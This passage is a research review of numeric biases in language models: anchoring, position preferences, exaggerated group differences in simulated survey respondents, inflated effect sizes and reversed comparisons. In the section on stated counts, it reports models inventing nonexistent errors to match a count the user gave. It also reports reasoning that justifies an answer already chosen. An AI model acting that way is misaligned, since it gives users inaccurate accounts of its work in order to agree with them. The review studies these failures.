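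Valencia-Clavijo recorded the direction of each shift and avoided sampling noise by calculating the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and taking the weighted average. The study tested six small open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. The prompts followed the wheel experiment but asked about other groups of countries, such as Asian or French-speaking ones, because the models might have memorized the original. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical difference between the high and low conditions was 7.2 percentage points, which gives an index of about 0.13, roughly a third of the human result. The averages mostly still rose with the anchor when the pair changed to 15 and 70, or 35 and 90, although those for Llama 2 7B sometimes fell.

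The measured strength of anchoring also depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment by combining nine models, five questions, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true value, three ways of introducing the anchor and two rules for outliers. The anchoring index ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher who reported only a few of these versions could conclude that models anchor like people, more strongly than people or not at all. Vaccaro therefore recommends that researchers publish their choice of models, prompts and analysis before they collect data.

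### Does reasoning help?

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The most successful made the model first set out a standard for judging the question and then use it to reach an answer. For Llama, this cut the share of affected questions from 34.7% to 24.7%. For Qwen, it cut the share among comparison questions from 43.3% to 34.5% but raised it among irrelevant statements from 35.0% to 50.0%, so the total hardly changed.

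The other remedies helped less or made things worse. Asking the models to think carefully slightly increased the share for both. Providing relevant background knowledge raised Llama's share to 50.5%, perhaps because it disturbed the answers in other ways. Further training on unanchored conversations lowered the totals by only 1 to 3 percentage points. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that asking for several estimates does not reliably reduce bias either.

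DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B are also much larger than most of the other models, so their low shares do not prove that reasoning protected them. A fairer test compares the same model with and without reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) did this for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and also compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones within the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The models made management decisions by choosing an option on a numbered scale. Each scenario had two versions with the same relevant information, but only one included an anchor.

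All seven models' answers moved toward the anchor, by 11% to 20% of the scale on average. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect, but the models reasoned only briefly. Claude used about 600 tokens on average at the highest setting and GPT-5.1 fewer than 120, so much longer reasoning might help. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced the effect in all five anchoring scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and with so few scenarios this could be due to chance.

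### Where the pull arises inside a model

To find out where an anchor takes effect, Huang and colleagues disrupted the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B, then restored it piece by piece to see which pieces brought back the original answer. Restoring the state at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the layers before the middle of the network. They conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it arises while the model is still combining words into basic meanings. But they traced only ten questions in one model.

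Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found that the location of the anchoring pathway depends on the model family. They turned 100 estimation questions from psychological experiments into multiple-choice questions with nine possible values, including the correct one and both anchors. A sentence about a slot machine introduced the anchor. The control prompt replaced the anchor with a string of X's of the same token length, so any difference had to come from the number.

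Answers from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B all shifted toward the anchors, as expected. For the tuned Qwen model, the low anchor lowered the average answer by 14% of the range of options and the high anchor raised it by 20%. For the tuned Llama model, the corresponding shifts were only 6% and 2%.

The researchers then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the anchor's gain on the correct answer. To check the ranking, they kept the most important connections in their control-prompt state and replaced everything else with its state under the anchored prompt. If the chosen connections account for the effect, the model should behave as if it had not seen the anchor. The important connections were concentrated in the earlier layers in Llama, consistent with the previous finding for that model, and mostly in the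 middle and later layers in Qwen.

About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high anchors, and connections chosen with low anchors accounted for the effect of high anchors almost as well as those chosen with high anchors did. This suggests that the models have a single mechanism that pulls answers toward the number, not separate tendencies to go too low or too high. However, the anchor is itself one of the multiple-choice options, so a simple tendency to repeat a number from the prompt would look the same. The pull may also work differently when a model writes its own estimate.

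Instruction tuning changed some of the pathways. In the base Qwen model with low anchors, the top 5% of its own connections recovered 92% of the anchoring effect, but the top 5% from the tuned version recovered only 29%. A correction made before tuning may therefore stop working afterward.

Valencia-Clavijo measured the anchor's influence by removing parts of the prompt in every possible combination and recording how the probabilities changed. The measured influence often did not match the change in the answers. In GPT-Neo-125M, a higher anchor usually raised the average answer but lowered the anchor's measured contribution. This can happen because the measure averages over all 101 possible percentages, so an anchor that made every percentage twice as probable would score highly without changing the answer.

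### Confidence

An anchor has less effect on a model that strongly favors one answer, as Owusu and Feldman showed in an earlier 2026 study, *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models*. Owusu and colleagues summarize that a confident model can resist an anchor even when its answer is wrong, while a model with low confidence remains susceptible even when its answer is accurate.

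The way models calculate probabilities may explain why an anchor has a much larger effect when the model is undecided. Suppose an anchor triples the odds of the answer it suggests. If the model originally gave that answer a probability of 1%, the probability rises to about 3%, and the model will almost always keep its own answer. If the original probability was 40%, it rises to 67%, and the anchor's answer becomes the most likely one.

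Anchors should therefore matter little for published statistics that a model has learned firmly, such as a national unemployment rate, and much more for a small town's figures. But a model may have learned an outdated or incorrect figure just as firmly, so giving the same answer whatever number the user mentions doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

### When a number in the prompt is evidence

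Moving toward a number in the prompt is often reasonable. Suppose a model estimates a town's union membership rate at 8%, and a local organizer asks whether it is really 14%. The organizer may have information that the model lacks. If the two figures are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the best estimate is 11%. A model that always moved halfway in this situation would be making no mistake, but its anchoring index would be 0.5, in the middle of the range of 0.4 to 0.6 that Huang and colleagues give for people.

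Researchers try to rule this out by using numbers that can't be informative. Tversky and Kahneman used a wheel for this reason, and the slot-machine sentences serve the same purpose. Comparison questions without a random source are less convincing. Someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords probably didn't pick that number at random, so an answer near it is somewhat reasonable when a model has no other information. This may partly explain why GPT-4o was affected on 36.7% of the comparison questions but only 12.8% of those with irrelevant statements, although the researchers also used different criteria for the two kinds.

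Bias is harder to distinguish from cooperation when the user states the number as a fact. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages, each with three to seven errors according to a human annotator. Yang stated in one prompt that the passage had two more errors than it did, and in another that it had two fewer. Between these prompts, the number of errors that the GPT and Claude models reported changed by 3.3 to 3.7 on average, or 82% to 94% of the four-error difference between the stated numbers. The two Gemini models' counts changed by only 0.1 to 0.2, but they were too low under every prompt.

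A count stated in the prompt could reverse the direction of the miscount. Without one, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 too many errors on average. It reported exactly two too many when the stated count was two too high, and 1.3 too few when the stated count was two too low.

Yang notes that the experiment cannot separate anchoring from following instructions or copying the number. A model could reasonably accept the user's count, but it should not invent errors to reach it. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt gave a count of six, it reported the same error and five unsupported ones, including four spaces that did not exist.

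Giving the models the correct count did not make them much better at finding the errors either. GPT-5.4's score for agreement with the annotator's count rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the same errors stayed near 0.20. Similarly, when someone asks a model to check a statistic and includes the figure in the question, a model that gives a similar figure may only be repeating what the user wrote. Asking without the figure provides a more independent check.

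### Choosing the first option or the higher number

Models can also misuse numbers that do matter to the question. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models short texts to continue. In one, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The next word should be "red" with a probability of about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. This error in a word's probability becomes a numeric error when someone uses the model to simulate many cases. If GPT-4o simulated this draw 1,000 times, it would produce about 997 red marbles instead of about 503.

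The researchers varied the numbers, the colors and their order so that each option had the higher number in half of the cases. This let them distinguish a preference for the higher number from a preference for a position. The larger GPT models mostly chose the color with the higher number. GPT-4o mini often chose the first color regardless of the numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B often chose the second. The color words also affected the choices. When the text mentioned purple before white, GPT-4o mini chose purple almost every time, but when white came first, it nearly always chose the color with more marbles.

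Instruction tuning strengthened these preferences. It taught the models to continue with one of the two colors instead of another word, but it also concentrated the probability on a single color. A fixed rule that gives 70% to the more numerous color and 30% to the other would have come closer to the correct probabilities than any of the 12 models.

In Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), the same team tested newer models on 10,000 new examples each. GPT-5.2 always favored the higher number, and GPT-4.1 mini almost always favored the first option. The researchers could read GPT-5.2's probabilities only with its reasoning turned off, so the result may not hold when the model reasons before answering.

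Models therefore tend to put too much probability on one option, but which option varies by model. Suppose a researcher uses a model to invent workers for a simulated town, and the prompt describes 10 union members and 90 nonmembers, in that order. A model that always chooses the option with the higher number would produce no union members, an error of −10 percentage points in the union share. A model that always chooses the first option would produce only union members, an error of +90 points. If the prompt listed the nonmembers first, the second model's error would also be −10 points.

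Anchoring is more consistent in direction across models than position preferences are. In the tests by Kraishan and by Owusu and colleagues, every model's answers moved toward the anchor on average, although by very different amounts. Averaging the answers of several models may therefore partly cancel their position preferences, but not the effect of an anchor.

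## Exaggerated group differences and effect sizes

A model that always picks the more likely option, as some models did with the marbles, can turn a small difference between two groups into a total one. Suppose 55% of the men in a town and 45% of the women support a new union contract. If a researcher uses such a model to simulate 100 men and 100 women, all the simulated men will support the contract and none of the simulated women will. The overall support of 50% is still correct, but the difference between the groups is 100 percentage points instead of 10.

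Models can also exaggerate a difference when they estimate it directly. One explanation comes from research on human stereotypes.

### Representativeness

In 2016, the economist Pedro Bordalo and three colleagues proposed that people overestimate how common a trait is in a group if the trait is more common there than elsewhere. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, restate their measure of how representative a trait is:

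representativeness = share of the group with the trait / share of the comparison group with the trait

Their example is red hair. About 10% of people of Irish descent have it, compared with less than 2% worldwide, a ratio above 5. Many people therefore think of the Irish as red-haired, although about nine in ten are not.

For answers on a numerical scale, the account gives this formula:

believed average = (1 + γ) × true average of the group − γ × true average of the comparison group

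Here γ is the strength of the exaggeration. Suppose Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3. With γ = 0.5, the believed averages are 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 6 for Republicans and 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 2 for Democrats. The difference doubles from 2 points to 4, but the signed errors of +1 and −1 average to zero. Shrinkage would instead make the difference too small.

If the two groups have the same true average, the formula returns that average for any γ. The account therefore requires a "kernel of truth", a real difference for people to exaggerate, and can't explain a difference that exists only in a model's output.

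### Political stereotypes

Jeoung and colleagues tested the account on six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 8B. They used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, in which Republicans and Democrats had placed themselves on scales for topics such as health insurance. The models had to estimate where each party stands, as people in the survey had also done.

The average γ was positive for every model, ranging from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, compared with 0.44 for people. In the example above, a γ of 0.44 would put Republicans at 5.9 instead of 5, and GPT-4's γ of 0.89 would put them at 6.8.

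These averages are imprecise. A γ of 1.66 would put Republicans at an impossible 8.3 on a seven-point scale. The formula for γ divides by the true difference between the parties, so a question on which they barely differ can produce a huge value. The standard deviations, from 0.71 to 2.19 for the models, are large compared with the averages. On a second questionnaire, about moral values, γ was smaller for most models and negative for Llama 3 8B.

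The comparison also treats a party's position as the average opinion of its supporters. If a party's platform is more extreme than its voters' opinions, a model that describes the platform correctly will appear to exaggerate. People faced the same ambiguity and exaggerated less, but models may be able to describe the platforms more accurately than most people can.

### Simulated survey respondents

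In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the profiles of real survey respondents and asked how each person would answer. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The American profiles came from the General Social Survey and listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. Other profiles came from the World Values Survey and covered 63 countries.

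The researchers measured how much of the variation in answers a characteristic explains:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

When group membership explains 0% of the variation in answers, knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their answer. At 100%, everyone in a group answers alike. On whether it is better for the man to work and the woman to take care of the home, political views explained about 10% of the variation in real answers but 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% in real answers and up to 67% in the models' answers.

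Because η² uses squared differences, these ratios overstate the exaggeration. The square root of η² is on the same scale as a correlation, and for gender roles it rises from about 0.3 to about 0.8, a factor of two and a half rather than six. These questions are also extreme cases. The median excess in η² on the American survey was only 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt.

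Small samples could account for part of that median. The researchers simulated about 100 respondents per question but calculated the real η² from thousands of people. If 100 people in seven political categories answered at random, political views would still appear to explain about 6% of the variation, but chance can't produce 60–69%.

The averages of the simulated groups were also too far apart. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical difference between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. Chance can inflate this measure. If 20% of people in each of seven categories hold a view and a researcher samples 14 from each, the highest and lowest categories will differ by almost 30 points on average. Simulated respondents vary less than real people, so chance should add less to their differences, but it probably adds something.

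Some differences were too large for this explanation to account for. Real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should provide for everyone. In the simulation, the difference was 74 points, with a margin of error from 60 to 86.

When Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of each answer, the models came close to the overall distribution of American opinion, so checking only the overall results would not have revealed the exaggerated differences between groups. Larger models did not exaggerate less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

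### Societies that look too similar

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) found the opposite error. It used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 (very inappropriate) to 2.5 (very appropriate). Each scenario placed one of 15 behaviors, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, in one of ten situations. Four models estimated the average rating in each society.

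For each scenario, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages. A ratio of 1 would mean that the estimates varied across societies as much as the survey averages did.

| Model | Ratio of estimated to measured variation | Correlation with the survey across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
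| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The estimated differences were less than half as large as the measured ones. Sampling noise in the survey explains little of this gap, because the estimated differences were 0.47 to 0.54 times as large as the measured ones after correcting for it.

Doubling the differences would nevertheless make the estimates worse, because the models often misjudged which societies were above or below average. Dividing the correlation by the ratio gives a rough calibration slope of 0.5 to 0.7, so a society that a model rates one point above average is typically only 0.5 to 0.7 points above it.

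The models understated some differences but exaggerated others. Within a society, their ratings of the 150 scenarios varied more than people's did. All four models also rated behavior as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average, which is a bias in one direction.

Asking in the local language reduced the compression but did not remove it. A lack of information about particular societies would lead to shrinkage, but Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack that information or fail to use it. The survey relied mostly on students and was not nationally representative. But students gave almost the same averages as the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy.

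### Why the two results differ

Chen and colleagues also found that their simulations exaggerated differences between countries, so the difference between comparing groups within a country and comparing whole countries can't fully explain why one study found exaggeration and the other compression.

Another possible cause is that a label was the only information in the prompt. Chen and colleagues told the models to base each answer only on the profile. Real people with the same profile give different answers because of their families, jobs and experiences, but the prompt included none of these details, so only the profile and random sampling could make a model's answers differ. Yet Eriksson and colleagues also gave the models little more than the name of a society, and they found compression. A label may therefore have a strong effect only when the training data closely associates it with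 the topic. There is far more text about what American conservatives think of gender roles than about where people in 90 societies read newspapers.

Simulating individuals also differs from estimating averages. The two studies used different measures, and the same model could be too high on one and too low on the other. Suppose the averages of real countries have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and people within each country have a standard deviation of 1.5. Country then explains 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.25), or 10%, of the variance. If a model reduces both standard deviations to 0.25, country explains 50% of the variance, even though the model makes countries too similar, because it shrinks the differences within countries even more.

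This could reconcile the results for η², but not the finding that the simulated averages were too far apart. Always choosing the most likely answer could push the averages apart, as in the union contract example. But when Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of every answer, the median excess in η² for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the American survey was 10 points, slightly more than the 8 points with single answers.

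*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) found that predictions about groups can be more stereotyped than first-person answers. The researchers showed abstract art and inkblots to people and to two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B. People wrote down their own associations or predicted those of a group, such as Republicans or city dwellers. The models answered as a member of a group or predicted the group's associations.

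The researchers then had both models guess the group from the words alone, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The guesses were 46–60% correct for people's own associations, so the groups hardly differed. They were 57–79% correct for people's predictions about the groups. When the models played group members, the guesses were mostly only somewhat better than chance, except for introverts and extroverts. When the models predicted the groups' associations, the guesses were between 71% and almost 100% correct.

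Zhao and colleagues conclude that people moderately exaggerate real tendencies, which fits the kernel-of-truth account, whereas the models invent differences. But because language models also did the guessing, they may have recognized familiar stereotypes more easily than real but unfamiliar differences.

Models therefore don't always exaggerate group differences when asked about individuals, or compress them when asked about groups. Chen and colleagues' prompt falls between Zhao and colleagues' two tasks, because it asks the model to predict how a described person would answer. A better test would ask the same models the same questions about the same groups in each format.

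### Known population distributions

The benchmark in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, by Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, comes close to such a test. It compares models with ten American datasets on subjects such as health, education, employment and crime. One question is "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" The benchmark treats the probability that a model answers "yes" as the model's estimate of the share of 16-year-olds who have used the drug.

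A score of 100 means the model's distribution is statistically indistinguishable from the real one, and 0 means it is no better than an uninformed guess. The best open-weight model scored 28 when the questions gave one characteristic, such as age, and 17 when they gave two to five.

The researchers also asked the models directly for the probability that a person with those characteristics has, say, used marijuana. These explicit estimates were often more accurate than shares read from a simulated person's answer. On the questions with several characteristics, asking directly raised Phi-4's score from 17 to 33 and Gemma 3 27B's from 13 to 33, but lowered Llama 3 8B's.

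Even so, every model did worse than a rule that always gives the average for the whole population, regardless of age, sex or income. That rule scored 46. A model would have beaten it by getting the overall average right and the group differences in the right direction but too small. The models must therefore have had the wrong overall average, assigned differences to the wrong groups or exaggerated them. The scores can't show which, because they measure the size of an error without its sign.

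These results reflect both recall and estimation. The models did relatively well on degrees by sex, occupations by sex and race, and arrests by sex and race, for which government websites publish the exact tables. Plečko and colleagues suggest that these tables were in the training data. Figures for detailed combinations of characteristics are rarely available online, so a model usually has to estimate them. None of the studies in this section shows whether models exaggerate published group differences that they recall, such as the difference in union membership rates between men and women.

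### Geographic rank errors

In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) found several errors that don't fit the pattern expected if models simply repeated negative stereotypes about poor regions, which would make those regions look worse than they are. They asked five models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, to rate places around the world from 0.0 to 9.9 on measures such as population density, then compared the ranking of the places with the ranking in real data.

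The models tended to rank population density too low in Africa and India. They ranked infant mortality too low in South and Southeast Asia, which made those regions look healthier than they are. They ranked the ratio of built-up to other land too high in less developed regions, which made them look more developed than they are.

Errors toward the middle are unavoidable in imperfect rankings. The place with the highest infant mortality can only be ranked correctly or too low, and the reverse is true of the place with the lowest. This may explain part of the regional pattern if, for example, places with high infant mortality are concentrated in a region whose infant mortality the model ranks too low.

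The models did favor richer regions on subjective topics. They generally rated residents as more intelligent, moral or attractive where more infants survive, with correlations of up to 0.70. There is no true value to compare these ratings with, so they have no signed error.

Both kinds of rating are judgments, not recalled figures. Manvi and colleagues note that the models can give the populations of African and Indian places when asked for numbers. A model could therefore rate a city's population density too low and still recall its population correctly.

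### Predicted effect sizes

An experiment also compares groups, usually one that receives a treatment and one that does not. The effect size is the difference in their outcomes, and a model exaggerates the effect if its number has the correct sign but is too far from zero.

In an early example, *Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) had copies of GPT-4 act out four situations: two people bargaining over a mug, a bail hearing, a job interview and an art auction. The simulations produced 12 effects. For example, each extra dollar in the buyer's budget raised the chance of a deal by 3.7 percentage points. The researchers then described the experiments to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the effects.

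GPT-4's predictions were on average 13.2 times as large as the measured effects. Ten of the 12 predictions were too large, and ten had the correct sign. Without the largest overestimate, the average falls to 5.3, which implies that this prediction was about 100 times the measured effect. Such ratios can occur when the measured effect is close to zero. In the job interview, for instance, each additional friendly phrase from the interviewer changed the chance of being hired by only about 0.2 percentage points.

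The measured effects came from simulations with GPT-4, not from experiments with people. GPT-4 overestimated how strongly its own copies would react, but the result doesn't show how much it would misjudge people's reactions.

Cui and colleagues (2025) compared simulated participants with real ones across dozens of published psychology experiments. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) reports that in this comparison GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of the main effects and 46–63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The simulated effects were often larger than in the original experiments, and some were statistically significant where the original study had found no significant effect.

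Simulated participants can inflate an effect size even if the difference between the group averages is correct. Researchers often standardize this difference by dividing it by the standard deviation of the answers. If a treatment raises people's ratings by 0.5 points and the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the standardized effect is 0.25. If simulated ratings rise by the same 0.5 points but have a standard deviation of 1, the standardized effect doubles to 0.5.

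Hoq and Weninger's own experiment shows how much the error depends on the model. In the experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and about half also saw a label with an AI system's assessment of each headline. The researchers gave three models the same headlines, a description of each participant and, if the participant had seen it, the label. The first results column shows how much higher people or models rated headlines that favored the participant's political side than those that favored the other side. The second shows the share of the variation in ratings that the labels explain, after accounting for political affiliation.

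| Source of the ratings | Own side minus other side, in points | Effect of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | About 0 | 16.8% |

GPT-5.2 came close to the human results on both measures. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, exaggerated the effect of the labels (about 0.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for people) but showed no political difference. The same set of answers can therefore exaggerate one difference and omit another, perhaps because an explicit accuracy label is easier for a model to use than a participant's politics.

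The errors also differ between attitudes and actions. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data on 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 messages about climate change. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and pro-environmental action.

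The simulated answers were about as close to individual people's answers as the predictions of simple statistical models fitted to human data. But estimates of the messages' effects based on the simulated answers were off by 8.7 to 9.4 percentage points on average, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the statistical models.

Li and Ji examined the direction of the errors more closely for three messages. GPT-4o mini generally overestimated the messages' effects on beliefs and policy support, but it underestimated the effect on action of one message, about a person's future self. It also linked attitudes and behavior too closely. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among people but 0.39 in the simulation. The model apparently predicted behavior partly from attitudes, although people who believe in climate change often do little about it.

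When the researchers added the answers of similar people to the prompt, all three models simulated individual answers more accurately, but the error in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

### Publication bias

Models may also overestimate effects because the studies in their training data do. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish an experiment that finds an effect than one that finds nothing. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison of psychology papers in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome.

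This selection exaggerates the size of published effects as well as their frequency. Suppose a treatment raises test scores by 2 points, and many research teams measure this with a standard error of 2 points. If journals publish only statistically significant increases, an estimate must exceed about 3.9 points to be published. The published estimates average about 5 points, two and a half times the true effect, even if every team reports its result honestly.

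A model that recalled these papers perfectly would also answer 5. Its signed error would be zero compared with the published figures but +3 compared with the true effect. Comparing the answer with the literature would not reveal this bias, but comparing it with a large experiment published regardless of its outcome could. The same bias could affect predictions if the model has learned that treatments described in research usually work.

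Lee proposes a way to test whether models overestimate clinical trials' chances of success, but reports no results. Researchers would select 200 to 500 completed trials and give models only the information available when each trial began. The models would estimate each trial's probability of success, and the researchers would compare these estimates with the outcomes. Lee expects the estimates to be too high for trials that failed.

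To show a bias, the models' average estimate over all trials would have to exceed the actual success rate. High estimates for failed trials would not be enough, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives some failed trials a good chance of success. If the average were too high, the cause could be publication bias, but it could also be post-training that made the models' answers more positive. Lee therefore also suggests comparing medical fields to see whether models make larger errors where publication bias is stronger. Both tests concern the chance of success, so measuring exaggerated effect sizes would require also asking the models for the size of each effect.

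Publication bias can't explain all the exaggeration in simulations. The General Social Survey publishes its results whether or not political groups differ, yet the models still exaggerated political differences in confidence in banks. Hoq and Weninger's three models were probably trained on much of the same scientific literature, but their estimates of the labels' effect ranged from slightly too low to far too high.

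## Reversed figures and figures that fit the story

A model that reports an effect of 2 points as 5 exaggerates it but still gets its direction right. Two further claims about models' errors are more serious, and people often confuse them. One is that models reverse figures, for example by naming the smaller of two cities as the larger, reporting a fall as a rise, or giving 90% where the true share is 10%. The other is that wrong figures tend to support the argument of the surrounding text. Either can happen without the other. A model that always names the more famous river as the longer one will reverse some comparisons whatever the user is arguing. A story can also lead a model to overstate or understate a figure without reversing it.

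To test for story-fitting, a researcher has to ask for the same figure in opposing contexts. Suppose the true rate is 10.0%, and a model answers 8.5% in the essay on decline and 11.5% in an essay on a union revival. The errors are −1.5 and +1.5 points, and the 3-point difference between them measures the effect of the story. The true rate cancels out of that difference, so the test works even for figures that nobody has published. From the first essay alone, a researcher couldn't distinguish story-fitting from a general tendency to underestimate the rate.

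Reversals are harder to interpret, because noise alone produces some of them. The membership rate is 10.4% for men and 9.6% for women. If each answer has independent noise of 1 percentage point, an unbiased model will put women ahead about 29% of the time. The same noise would almost never reverse the public and private sectors, whose rates are 32.9% and 5.9%. Reversals therefore suggest a bias only if the true difference is large compared with the noise, or if most of them favor the same kind of answer.

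Swapping a share with its complement can look like a pull toward the middle when only average answers are examined. If a model makes this mistake in 5% of its answers and is otherwise exactly right, its average answer is 14% for a true share of 10% and 86% for a true share of 90%. Costello and Watts's formula for misread memories gives the same averages when 5% of the marks are misread. The individual answers would reveal the swap, because they would all be 10% or 90%. No study found so far has counted such swaps in models' answers.

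### Comparing by position and fame

A model can get a comparison backwards even when the numbers it would give for the two items rank them correctly. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The questions covered ten attributes, including city populations, building heights and people's follower counts. The researchers paired each item once with an item from the lower half of the ranking and once with an item from the upper half, so some comparisons were close and others were easy.

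The researchers used 12 prompts for each pair. Three wordings asked which item had the higher value and three asked which had the lower, and each wording was used with the names in both orders. Separately, they asked for each item's value and kept the answer in which the model was most confident.

Ranking the items by the model's numbers gave the right order much more often than asking the model to compare them. The smallest models' comparisons were barely better than chance. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B's numbers ranked the items more accurately than much larger models' numbers did, but their direct comparisons were less accurate.

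Lehmann and colleagues tested three cues that the models might have used instead of the numbers:

- position, meaning which name came first in the question
- popularity, based on page views
- word association, meaning whether the name tends to appear in similar contexts to words like "longest" or to words like "shortest"

These cues often point to the right answer. Mount Everest, for instance, is famous because it is the highest mountain. The researchers therefore selected comparisons in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of whether the model's own numbers were in the right order. They then calculated a risk ratio for each cue:

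risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favors the right answer / accuracy when it favors the wrong one

Position was the strongest of the three cues in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B. The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. In the largest models, the ratio for the model's own numbers was around 1.5. In most of the small and medium-sized models, the order of the names mattered more than the numbers.

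A popularity ratio of 1.2 means that a model with 50% accuracy when the less famous item is larger has 60% accuracy when the more famous item is larger. Errors from this cue consistently overstate the size of famous things and understate the size of obscure ones. Errors from position don't consistently favor either, because they depend on the order in which the user lists the names. Outside the balanced test, more famous things are often larger, so the popularity cue should help more often than it does in the test. The remaining reversals should mostly involve large but little-known places, such as a city of several million people that is rarely in the news.

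The largest models relied on their own numbers mainly when the two values were far apart and the numbers were fairly accurate. The smaller models were much less selective. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points but did not remove the inconsistency, although the researchers allowed only 1,024 tokens for the reasoning. In many of the reasoning texts the researchers read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. The study included no model as large as the leading commercial ones, which may use such cues less.

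Units can mislead models in a similar way. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that comparisons are easy for a model when the number and the unit favor the same answer and difficult when they conflict. For example, 900 meters has the larger number but 2 kilometers has the larger unit. The wording of the question may matter too. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) tests this with comparisons phrased around "more", "less" or "equal", and records whether each model's errors tend toward one of those answers.

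### Effects with the wrong sign

An experimental effect is also a comparison, and a model can predict the wrong sign for it. GPT-4 exaggerated most of the simulated effects described earlier but usually got their sign right. Li and Ji cite several comparisons with human experiments in which simulations got the direction of effects right but exaggerated their size. The predicted sign should be less reliable for effects close to zero, because noise easily reverses a small difference, such as the one between men's and women's union membership.

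Li and Ji also tested whether a simulated effect changes when the message does. They edited three messages about climate change by paraphrasing them, removing their persuasive force or reversing it. GPT-4o mini's predictions for attitudes mostly changed as expected. Reversing a message about the scientific consensus lowered its predicted effect on belief in climate change by 4.5 percentage points and on policy support by 3.7.

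The predictions for pro-environmental action did not follow this pattern. Reversing the same message lowered its predicted effect on action by only 1.3 points, and removing its persuasive content raised the predicted effect by 3.5 points, although a message should not work better without that content. At least for this small model and these messages, the sign of a predicted effect is therefore less trustworthy for behavior than for opinions.

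### When text and numbers disagree

A model can also get a direction wrong because its sources conflict. A report might describe union membership as recovering while the table below shows a decline. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, studied such conflicts by generating artificial series of 16 risk values between 0 and 1 and asking models whether the next value would be above or below 0.5. Each prompt also contained a verbal summary, without figures, of a different series that led to the opposite answer.

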